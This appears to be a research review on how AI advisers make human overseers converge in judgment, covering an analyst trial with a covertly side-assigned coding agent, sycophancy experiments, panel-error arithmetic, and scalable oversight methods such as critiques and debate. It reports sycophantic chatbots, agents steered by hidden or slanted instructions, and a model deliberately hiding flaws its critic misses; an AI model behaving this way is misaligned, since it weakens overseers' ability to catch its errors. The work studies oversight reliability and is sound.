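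Participants analysed data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

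| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

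Both options were defensible each time. For instance, an advisory service could raise costs as well as yields per hectare, so the choice of measure could change the conclusion.

In Cornelißen's (2026) study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, but to switch if the data clearly supported the other one. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

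On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip set the agent's side, so anyone who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time. A better measure of the agent's influence is the difference between how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it (roughly 86%) and when the agent favoured the alternative (roughly 14%). That difference was 72 percentage points, so the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, assuming that nobody deliberately went against the agent.

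Participants who had already taken a position switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% when it agreed. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people with a single AI adviser switched less readily, but the questions had right answers. The 60% figure comes from few cases, because in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken any position.

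Research experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, and neither did self-rated expertise, education or distrust of AI, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the trial by the Chinese technology site IT之家. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### How early choices settle the final one

The coin flip for the final recommendation had less effect. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial measured it much less precisely than the effect on analytical decisions, because each participant made four of those decisions but only one recommendation. Participants also seemed 23 percentage points more likely to contradict their own estimate when the agent favoured doing so, but that result was not significant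 either.

By the time participants reached the recommendation, however, the agent had already influenced the work behind it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure because there were so few recommendations. The obvious explanation for it is that the earlier choices shaped the productivity estimate, which participants then compared with the board's threshold. An analyst could weigh the last step independently and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the coin flips that assigned the agent's sides.

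A person auditing an AI system could end up in the same position. If a model suggests which transcripts to sample and what should count as misconduct, those suggestions may determine much of the verdict before the auditor starts writing it.

The agent also made the analyses better and faster. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. These gains are a good reason to use the agent, but they make its influence harder to notice. As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors will miss a choice between two acceptable options.

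Several features of the trial may have increased the agent's influence. The researchers had told it to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject area, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An auditor with years of experience with one kind of model failure might be harder to sway. The trial also covered only one task, with synthetic data, in a single session.

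The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun, which weakens the assurance registration normally gives that nobody chose the analysis to suit the results. This weakness matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but more for results near the threshold for statistical significance.

### Where people think their reasons came from

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

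They may still have known that the agent influenced them. People justifying a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying where they first heard them, and nearly half of the participants did not call the recommendation mainly their own. But a reader would have learned almost nothing from their explanations about the agent's part in the decision. Their confidence would not have helped either, since participants who always sided with the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

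Experienced people can be particularly bad at recognising such influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, even though the estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment. Glickman and Sharot's participants likewise misjudged how much each algorithm had affected them.

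Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Anyone who compares several overseers' reports faces the same problem. If two auditors both decide that a model's odd behaviour was harmless and give the same reason, a reader would normally assume they had thought of it independently, but both may have got it from the same AI adviser.

### Why a shared default matters more than a random lean

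The trial used coin flips to vary the advice participants received. Teams that use the same model in practice don't have this protection against all getting the same advice. When the researchers tested an agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options by default in 91% of runs.

Suppose two analysts each end up with their agent's preferred option 86% of the time. If separate coin flips set the two agents' preferences, the analysts will agree on a given decision half the time, no more often than if they had chosen at random. If both agents have the same preference, the analysts will agree whenever both accept it or both reject it:

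0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

The chance that they agree on all four analytical decisions rises from about 6% to about 33%, if each decision is independent of the others.

Random leans also cancel out across a large group. About half of the agents would favour each option, and readers would see from the disagreement that the choice was open. A shared default pushes everyone in the same direction, however many analysts there are, so readers would see a consensus and might never learn that another option was defensible. According to IT之家, the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and say it could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. In a post about its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a related concern that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape how whole societies understand themselves.

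The 76% figure depends on the assumption that people would follow an agent's default lean as readily as they followed an assigned one. They might not, because an agent that isn't told to take a side may present the alternatives more fairly. Every participant's agent was assigned a side, so the trial cannot show how much difference the instruction makes.

There is also evidence that models' defaults are not always so uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, the same task that 73 teams of human researchers had already done with identical data. They ran each agent 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code's were more varied, and it tried about 53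 statistical models per run, compared with about 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams.

The agents' estimates mostly stayed close to the human ones, but Claude Code's results were more uniform. In the human sample, 19% of results showed a statistically significant positive effect of immigration on support and 22% a statistically significant negative one, compared with 4% and 19% for Claude Code. Both agents also differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale. The researchers think this may reflect a shared tendency to build the scale more uniformly.

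These findings are compatible with the 91% figure. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every statistical model that an agent tried, whereas the cooperative's analysts needed one answer to each question. An agent can try 50 approaches and still usually recommend the same one. The immigration task was also far more open-ended than choices between two options. A model's default may therefore be strong on some oversight tasks and weak on others. A lab could measure its strength by running the model repeatedly on the same case before giving the model to a team.

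Shared instructions could produce agreement even if a model's methods vary. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. If a lab gave all its reviewers an agent with the same slanted instruction, the agents' conclusions could shift together, and checking their calculations would reveal little.

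### When the model takes each person's side

A model may give different people different advice. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and favour views the users already seem to hold. If two people with opposite views each consult such a chatbot, both people's views might become more extreme.

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited about 1,500 adults in the United States. Each person completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, or rating a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they decided straight away, and on others they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to behave like ChatGPT, or with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

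The researchers compared the average decisions of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. They measured the gap in standard deviations, which puts dollars, hours and ratings on a common scale:

| Before deciding | AI's arguments that supported the person's leaning | Gap between opposite-leaning groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

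Although the ordinary chatbot favoured people's initial views, it narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Each group moved about half that distance. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this effect, and the remaining difference from no chat was not statistically significant.

The estimates were in the direction of convergence for 25 of the 30 tasks, although only 10 were significant even at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Convergence did not differ detectably between questions with a right answer and matters of preference.

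The 0.22 estimate may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone who already leans toward one has little room to move further that way, so almost any change brings the groups together. When the researchers used people's confidence that an option was right instead of their choices on those tasks, the overall estimate fell to about 0.13.

Most experts surveyed expected the opposite result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. While 82.3% predicted that it would move people's views further apart, only 10.0% predicted at least as much convergence as the experiment found. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy before they answered, which may have made divergence seem more likely. Still, expert intuition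 seems a poor basis for predicting whether a group of overseers will keep its range of views.

### How biased advice can still bring people together

The weight on advice helps explain the result. If two people give the same weight, w, to whatever advice they receive, then:

gap afterward = (1 − w) × gap before + w × gap between the two pieces of advice

Suppose two graders start at 40 and 80 points, and a sycophantic model suggests 50 to the first and 70 to the second. If each grader gives the suggestion a weight of 0.5, they end at 45 and 75, and the gap between them falls from 40 points to 30. Although each suggestion is on the grader's own side of the midpoint, the gap narrows because the suggestions are closer together than the initial scores. The gap would have stayed at 40 if the model had repeated each grader's score, and fallen to 20 if it had given both graders the same score.

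By this reasoning, overseers will converge most when a model gives everyone the same advice. Grading software that shows a model's verdict before the grader gives an opinion would have that effect, because the model can't tailor its verdict to the grader's view. The analysts' agent often couldn't tailor its advice either, since it usually stated its preference first.

Convergence is not evidence of accuracy, because the formula does not include the true score. Suppose the right score is 60. If the model gives both graders a score of 60, they end at 50 and 70, and their average remains correct. If it gives them both 80, they end at 60 and 80. The gap is again 20 points, but their average is now 10 points too high.

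Conlon and Schwardmann found that, on tasks with right answers, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so their convergence was an improvement on average. But the chatbot could still have been consistently wrong on particular questions. On those, people who consult it may all make the same error, much as participants in Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments repeated the AI's errors.

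The analyst trial shows how readily people adopt a preference decided by a coin flip. Because neither option was wrong, the trial cannot show whether people converge on errors. However, a team that deferred as much on questions with right answers would also share the model's mistakes.

### Information, persuasion or going along

People may come to share a model's views because its advice contains useful information, because its arguments are persuasive whether or not the view is right, or because accepting a suggestion is easier than thinking of an alternative. The first reason is the least worrying for oversight.

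Useful information best explains much of the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found. Accuracy rose, and people converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the right answer. They did not converge more after longer conversations, which is evidence against extra time to think as the cause. It is also unlikely that people were just going along with the chatbot, because it mostly supported their initial leanings, so anyone who merely accepted its overall slant would have moved further in that direction.

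However, the evidence about the content of conversations is only correlational, and accuracy can be measured only where there is a right answer. When a chatbot changes how much someone gives to a stranger, it is much harder to tell whether the chatbot informed or persuaded them. Many judgments about whether an AI's answer is helpful or harmful are difficult for the same reason.

A coin flip chose the agent's side, so better information cannot explain why analysts took that side so often. The agent's arguments may have been honest and informative, but someone who heard equally good arguments for both options would have had no reason to prefer the one the coin selected. Participants could not have known about the coin flip, though, and a person who believes that a capable agent has weighed both options can reasonably treat its preference as evidence.

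Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests they just went along. But the high rate of switching among people who had already taken a position and the fact that the most deferential participants were no less sure of their recommendations look more like persuasion. The repeated arguments fit both accounts, because someone who accepted a suggestion without much thought could still use the agent's reasons when asked to justify it.

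Analysts whom the agent had persuaded would probably bring the same preference to their next project, even without AI, while those who had merely gone along with it would be free to decide differently. A follow-up task without the agent could separate the two groups, but the trial did not include one. While they were using the agent, both groups would submit the same reports, so a lab that relied on their independence would lose it either way.

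### One consultation or hundreds

Neither experiment tested repeated use over a long period. The analysts worked with the agent for a single session. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven conversations in about an hour, each about a different task. Convergence showed no trend from the first task to the last, but an hour is too short to rule out slow change.

The results still matter for oversight because they show that people can lose their independence from one another without any lasting change in how they think. Overseers who judge well alone may submit very similar verdicts whenever they consult the same model. Having some of them work without it could be enough to restore their differences. But if their unaided judgments also drifted gradually toward the model's, as first answers did in the faces experiment, the whole team would drift in the same direction, and removing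 the model would no longer be enough.

The closest thing to evidence about long-term use comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which participants who used AI tools at least weekly outside the experiment converged more than those who used them less often (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that experienced users expect flattery and correct for it, which lets them extract more of the useful information. That would be a reassuring effect of practice, but the comparison cannot establish that AI use caused the difference. Frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may use AI more because they were already more receptive to its advice.

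## When does better advice make for a weaker check?

People who consult the same model tend to converge in their judgments, and with a good model each of them usually becomes more accurate. For a lab that relies on several overseers, the convergence can offset the gain in accuracy, because a panel's strength comes partly from its members making different mistakes. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large this trade-off can be.

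### Ten graders and one model

Suppose n graders score the same answer and a lab averages their scores. Each grader's own error has variance s and is unrelated to the model's error or the other graders'. The model's error has variance t. Everyone sees the model's score and gives it weight w, so a grader's final error is (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the model's. It follows that:

one grader's error variance = (1 − w)²s + w²t

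panel average's error variance = (1 − w)²s/n + w²t

correlation between two graders' errors = w²t / ((1 − w)²s + w²t)

Averaging n graders' scores divides the variance from their own errors by n, but it doesn't reduce the model's error, because that error is the same in every score.

Suppose there are ten graders, s = 1 and t = 0.25. If one unit is 10 points on a 100-point scale, a grader's typical error is about 10 points and the model's is about 5.

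| Weight on the model | One grader's error variance | Panel average's error variance | Correlation between two graders' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.071 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.088 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1 |

The formula from Bednarik and Schultze gives 0.8 as the best weight for a single grader. This weight cuts the grader's error variance from 1 to 0.2, which makes one advised grader as accurate as the average of five unaided ones. But it raises the panel's error variance from 0.1 to 0.164, so the average of ten advised graders is only as accurate as that of about six unaided ones. Adding more advised graders would barely help, because the model's error alone contributes 0.16.

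The best weight for the panel is s/(s + nt), or about 0.29, which reduces its error variance to 0.071. A lab could get the same result without showing graders the model's score, by averaging their ten unaided scores and then mixing in the model's score with a weight of 0.29. Advice improves this panel as long as the weight stays below about 0.57. Discounting advice to a weight of 0.39, the average in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, would leave each grader with twice the lowest error variance they could achieve, but would give the panel an error variance of 0.075, which is close to its best.

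### The gap that reveals a model's error

A lab that uses graders to check the model also needs to notice when they disagree with it. If a grader gives the model's advice a weight of w, the gap between the grader's score and the model's shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size. With a weight of 0.8, only a fifth of the gap remains.

Suppose the model scores an answer 10 points too high. Ten unaided graders would on average score it 10 points lower than the model, but after advice the gap would be only 2 points. Suppose also that the lab reviews every answer on which the panel and the model differ by more than 5 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, the lab would review about 94% of answers with this 10-point error when graders are unaided, and almost none when they are advised.

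In this simple model, the lab could recover the lost cases by lowering its threshold to 1 point, because advice shrinks every gap by the same factor. But real overseers respond to advice in different ways. Some copy it outright, as the general practitioners in the cancer study did in many of their responses, and lowering the threshold can't recover a disagreement when the two scores are identical. The lab could instead compare the model's score with the scores graders gave before seeing it. That would work unless those first scores had also drifted toward the model's, as people's first answers did in the experiment with faces.

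### If the graders already share errors

The illustration assumes that unaided graders make unrelated mistakes, which is rarely true. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors. If r is the correlation between graders' own errors, an unaided panel has an error variance of s(r + (1 − r)/n), so averaging removes less of the error. These are the results for the ten graders:

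| Correlation between graders' own errors | Panel without the model | Panel with a weight of 0.8 on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.168 |
| 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.175 |

Once the correlation exceeds about 0.07, even a weight of 0.8 makes the panel's average more accurate, so average accuracy suffers only when overseers are unusually independent. The warning sign is lost however independent they are, because that weight shrinks the gap between the panel and the model to a fifth of its original size.

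People often make the same errors even when they judge separately. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, analysed data on people labelling images, identifying emotions in video clips and forecasting world events. For the images, three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For the clips and the forecasts, the figure was 2.7 times. Some items are hard for nearly everyone. Choosing better judges helped less than expected. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with a predicted 0.15%.

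Sharing information seems to add to this. Pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. People may not have joined teams at random, so the comparison does not prove that seeing the forecasts caused the extra shared errors. If seeing them did cause those errors, a model that every overseer consults could have a similar effect.

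### When shared errors matter most

Whether shared errors cause more failures depends on the decision rule. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example with two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a failure requires both to be wrong, it happens in 4% of cases when the errors are independent and 20% when they always coincide. If one wrong judgment is enough to cause a failure, the rate falls from 36% when the errors are independent to 20% when they always coincide.

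Much oversight is of the first kind. When either of two reviewers can block a piece of code, a flaw gets through only if both miss it. If both rely on the same model and miss the same flaws, the second review adds no protection. The second kind arises when each reviewer checks a different part of a program and the program works only if both are right.

Agreement among overseers also becomes weaker evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or wrong. By their formula, when three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time all agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If all three copied a model with the same accuracy, they would always agree but be right only 80% of the time.

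### Experiments on crowds

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on how convergence affects a group's accuracy. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

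When students saw other people's estimates, their own became more alike, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so someone relying on that range would have been more easily misled. The students still became more confident.

The researchers explain the result with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

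collective error = average individual error − diversity

All three terms use squared distances, and diversity is the spread of the estimates around their average. In the illustration with ten graders, the unaided panel has an expected collective error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When the graders put a weight of 0.8 on the model, that error rises to 0.2 − 0.036 = 0.164, because the advice reduces individual error by 0.8 but diversity by 0.864.

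The experiment does not show that social influence makes groups less accurate. Lorenz and colleagues note that collective error fell slightly when students could see other people's estimates, and their statistical tests partly support the decline. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found a clearer benefit when they let groups of eight to ten students discuss each question online for 90 seconds. The students' estimates converged on most questions and became significantly more accurate on 12 of 16. These students could exchange reasons as well as numbers, which may have helped them recognise better estimates.

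However, those accuracy scores were for individuals. As in the grader example, everyone in a group can become more accurate while the average of their judgments becomes less accurate, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 people. It concludes that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how concentrated influence is in a few people. A model that every overseer consults would be an extreme case of concentrated influence. But the influence in these experiments came from other participants, so the results cannot show whether a more accurate AI would make up for the lost diversity of estimates.

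### When people can tell good advice from bad

The illustration also assumes that graders give the model's advice the same weight in every case. If they could recognise and ignore its mistakes, they would gain accuracy without sharing its errors.

Something like this happened in two experiments with medical trainees in China, reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). In one of them, 336 trainees judged whether lung scans showed cancer. An AI that was right on 25 of the 30 scans raised their accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%. It raised the accuracy of majority votes among three trainees even more, from 70.5% to 82.6%. Without AI, these votes were 5.1 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the trainees' errors had been independent. With AI, the gap was 2.3 points. Trainees rejected the AI's answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when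 it was right.

Still, trainees with AI help missed 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for those without it. The trainees with AI help had become more accurate overall by raising far fewer false alarms.

The timing of the help mattered too. Trainees who had seen the AI's analyses only during training were more accurate when they later worked alone, but their committees fell slightly further short of independence, by 6.4 points. In the other experiment, trainees had AI help with the first 15 scans and then judged 15 more alone. On the second 15, they were more accurate than trainees who had never had help, and their committees came closer to independence. So AI help does not always make people's unaided errors more alike, at least among motivated novices who examine every scan themselves.

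People sometimes follow advice that is worse than their own judgment. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, first alone and then with an algorithm's prediction. Advice improved predictions on average. But a human check is most useful when the person starts out closer to the truth than the algorithm. This happened on 36% of predictions, and in about a third of those cases seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's prediction worse.

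### Separate judgments and a tie-breaker

A lab could try to avoid these problems by collecting human and AI judgments separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

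The researchers used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They calculated what the method would have decided for every possible pair of unaided people, then compared those decisions with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way.

The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right, which were 77% of the total. On the rest, the method did worse than advised people and worse still than people with no AI at all:

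| Accuracy of the tie-break method, compared with | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| People working alone | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

The majority rule itself causes part of the loss. The AI has one of three votes, so when it is wrong, both people have to be right to outvote it. If people were right 70% of the time regardless of the AI's answer, both would be right in only 49% of the cases the AI got wrong.

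The other part comes from people making the same mistakes as the AI without being influenced by it. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tie-breaker, who had not seen the AI's answer, chose the right answer 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if it was wrong. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong and they had started with the right answer, keeping it 80% of the time. But they had an easier task than the tie-breakers, who had to find the right answer from scratch.

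Keeping judgments separate prevents a model from influencing an overseer on the case at hand, but their errors may still be correlated. In the grading example, a grader's errors are typically twice as large as the model's. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3, then on answers that the model scores 10 points too high, the grader would on average be 6 points too high (0.3 × 2 × 10) before seeing any advice. That leaves an average gap of 4 points between their scores, which adding more graders of the same kind would not widen.

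Such similarity arises partly because some cases mislead both people and machines, and partly because language models learn from human writing. Spiro compared the average forecasting biases of three models with those of human forecasters on questions about five topics, such as technology and health. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the models' and humans' biases had a correlation of 0.87, and these forecasters could hardly have picked up the bias from chatbots. With only five topics, this is suggestive at best. Spiro detected no shift toward the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, but the sample was too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

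In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how the correlation between human and machine decisions affects the tie-break method. If the decisions are nearly identical, the method can no longer beat both the machine alone and a majority vote of three people. They also cite evidence that people's decisions usually correlate more with other people's than with a machine's. An AI can therefore improve accuracy more than another person would as an extra voter, but giving it a vote makes its errors harder to overturn, which weakens the check on the AI.

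The datasets differ from AI oversight. Many of the AIs were specialised classifiers, not language models, and people were judging skin lesions or videos rather than the AI's own work. In some datasets, the researchers counted an AI's "unsure" as a wrong answer. The method also depends on people being able to judge a case alone. On a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, it did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. Overseers may also struggle to judge alone the material they most want help with.

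In the pooled data, the tie-break method beats unaided people unless accepting an AI's error is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, and the effects in the table stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 90 times. A lab labelling routine answers would be well below both thresholds and should probably use the method. For a lab looking for sabotage in code that controls important systems, one missed case could be far more harmful than 90 false alarms, so people working without the AI could be the better check despite their lower accuracy.

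## What does this mean for scalable oversight?

Checking a capable language model without AI help is often impractical. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues concluded in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' output unaided. Scalable oversight methods therefore give people advice from models while they grade.

The advice can take several forms. An annotator may see a model's suggested label for each text. A grader may start from a model's critique, which lists alleged faults in an answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the person can usually question it.

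| Set-up | Does the person see a model's view before forming one? | Does the person learn whether the verdict was right? | Is the adviser related to the model being judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels | Yes, unless the software hides the label at first | Rarely, and many labels are matters of opinion | Depends on the lab |
| Critiques | Usually | Rarely, because nobody has a full list of the flaws | Often the same model or a close relative |
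| Debate | Usually, but the person sees both sides | Only if someone knows the answer | The debaters are usually the models under judgment |
| Single adviser | Usually, and the person sees one side | Only if someone knows the answer | The adviser is usually the model under judgment |

The single-adviser set-up is the closest to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept its answer.

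### Suggested labels

Software can present a suggested label more or less intrusively. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on labelling quotes, tested a plain list of suggested tags, the same list credited to AI, and coloured highlights, which the researchers considered the strongest suggestion. They used labels from annotators who saw no suggestions as the ground truth.

That choice of standard matters when a lab uses human labels to evaluate a model. Suppose unaided annotators would reject 25 of a model's 100 labels, but would accept 10 of those when the model suggests them. If the lab treats the assisted labels as correct, the model's measured accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, although the model has not improved.

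*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label texts for what they reveal about the speaker, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had entered their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model had labeled some cases that annotators missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. This order records what annotators thought before they saw the model's labels, and still allows those labels to be used to find omissions. But a review of disagreements cannot find errors that the annotator and the model share.

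### What critiques help people catch

The case for AI assistance rests on how much people miss without it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), labelers looked for flaws in summaries, some of which other labelers had deliberately made misleading. Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those who also saw eight model-written critiques. Assistance did not lead labelers to accept many more bad criticisms. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers.

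However, assisted labelers probably found fewer flaws themselves. They reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted labelers, but they took about as many from the model as unassisted labelers found in total, so they contributed roughly half as many critiques of their own. Some of the model's critiques must have covered flaws they would have found anyway, so this doesn't show that they had stopped looking. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took from the model.

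McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It caught far more deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone.

Yet these pairs caught only about as many bugs as the critic did by itself. The contractors mainly reduced the critic's false alarms. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so they filtered the critic's findings more than they searched for bugs themselves. This filtering is useful, but it offers little protection against bugs the critic misses.

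The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, substantially lowered the rating because of it. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave ratings that low only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had flagged something. It still shows that contractors working without critiques had missed many faults in the training data.

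In both studies the critic was closely related to the model it criticised. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write some of the summaries and to critique them, while McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT and their versions of ChatGPT from the same checkpoint. A related critic can still help labelers, who found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries when working alone and with 78% when they had the model's own critiques. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a poor answer without describing its flaw, and a labeler who relies on critiques will not hear about those flaws.

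A lab should compare how many errors, and which kinds, people catch with and without help. Suppose unaided graders catch 27% of flaws of every kind, while assisted graders catch 60% of the flaws that the critic can describe but only 15% of the others, because they search less. Assisted graders then catch more flaws overall unless the flaws that the critic can't describe make up more than about 73% of the total. A share that high seems unlikely for honest mistakes by an ordinary model, but it is more plausible if a model deliberately hides flaws and can predict which ones its critic tends to miss.

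### One adviser or two

Debate is meant to stop a person from hearing only one side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people and AI models judge questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters and advisers could read the stories, and software verified their quotations. A single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

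| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Even an adviser who was wrong half the time helped people considerably, because its quotations gave them evidence they would otherwise have lacked. Khan and colleagues report that wrong advisers lowered accuracy. Often, people had failed to get the adviser to reveal the passages that mattered. Overall accuracy was 78%, so people must have been right at least about 56% of the time when the adviser was wrong. That minimum assumes they were always right when the adviser was right.

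In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments by the same AI judge raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point with a single adviser. This is consistent with how panels work, since adding judges cannot cancel out an error that they all get from one adviser.

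The human judges worked for weeks and received no feedback after their initial training. Withholding feedback made it easier to compare the set-ups fairly, but such a comparison cannot show whether the judges' unaided judgment changed over that time.

Later experiments also found that debate helps people more than a single adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after hearing one adviser that was right half the time.

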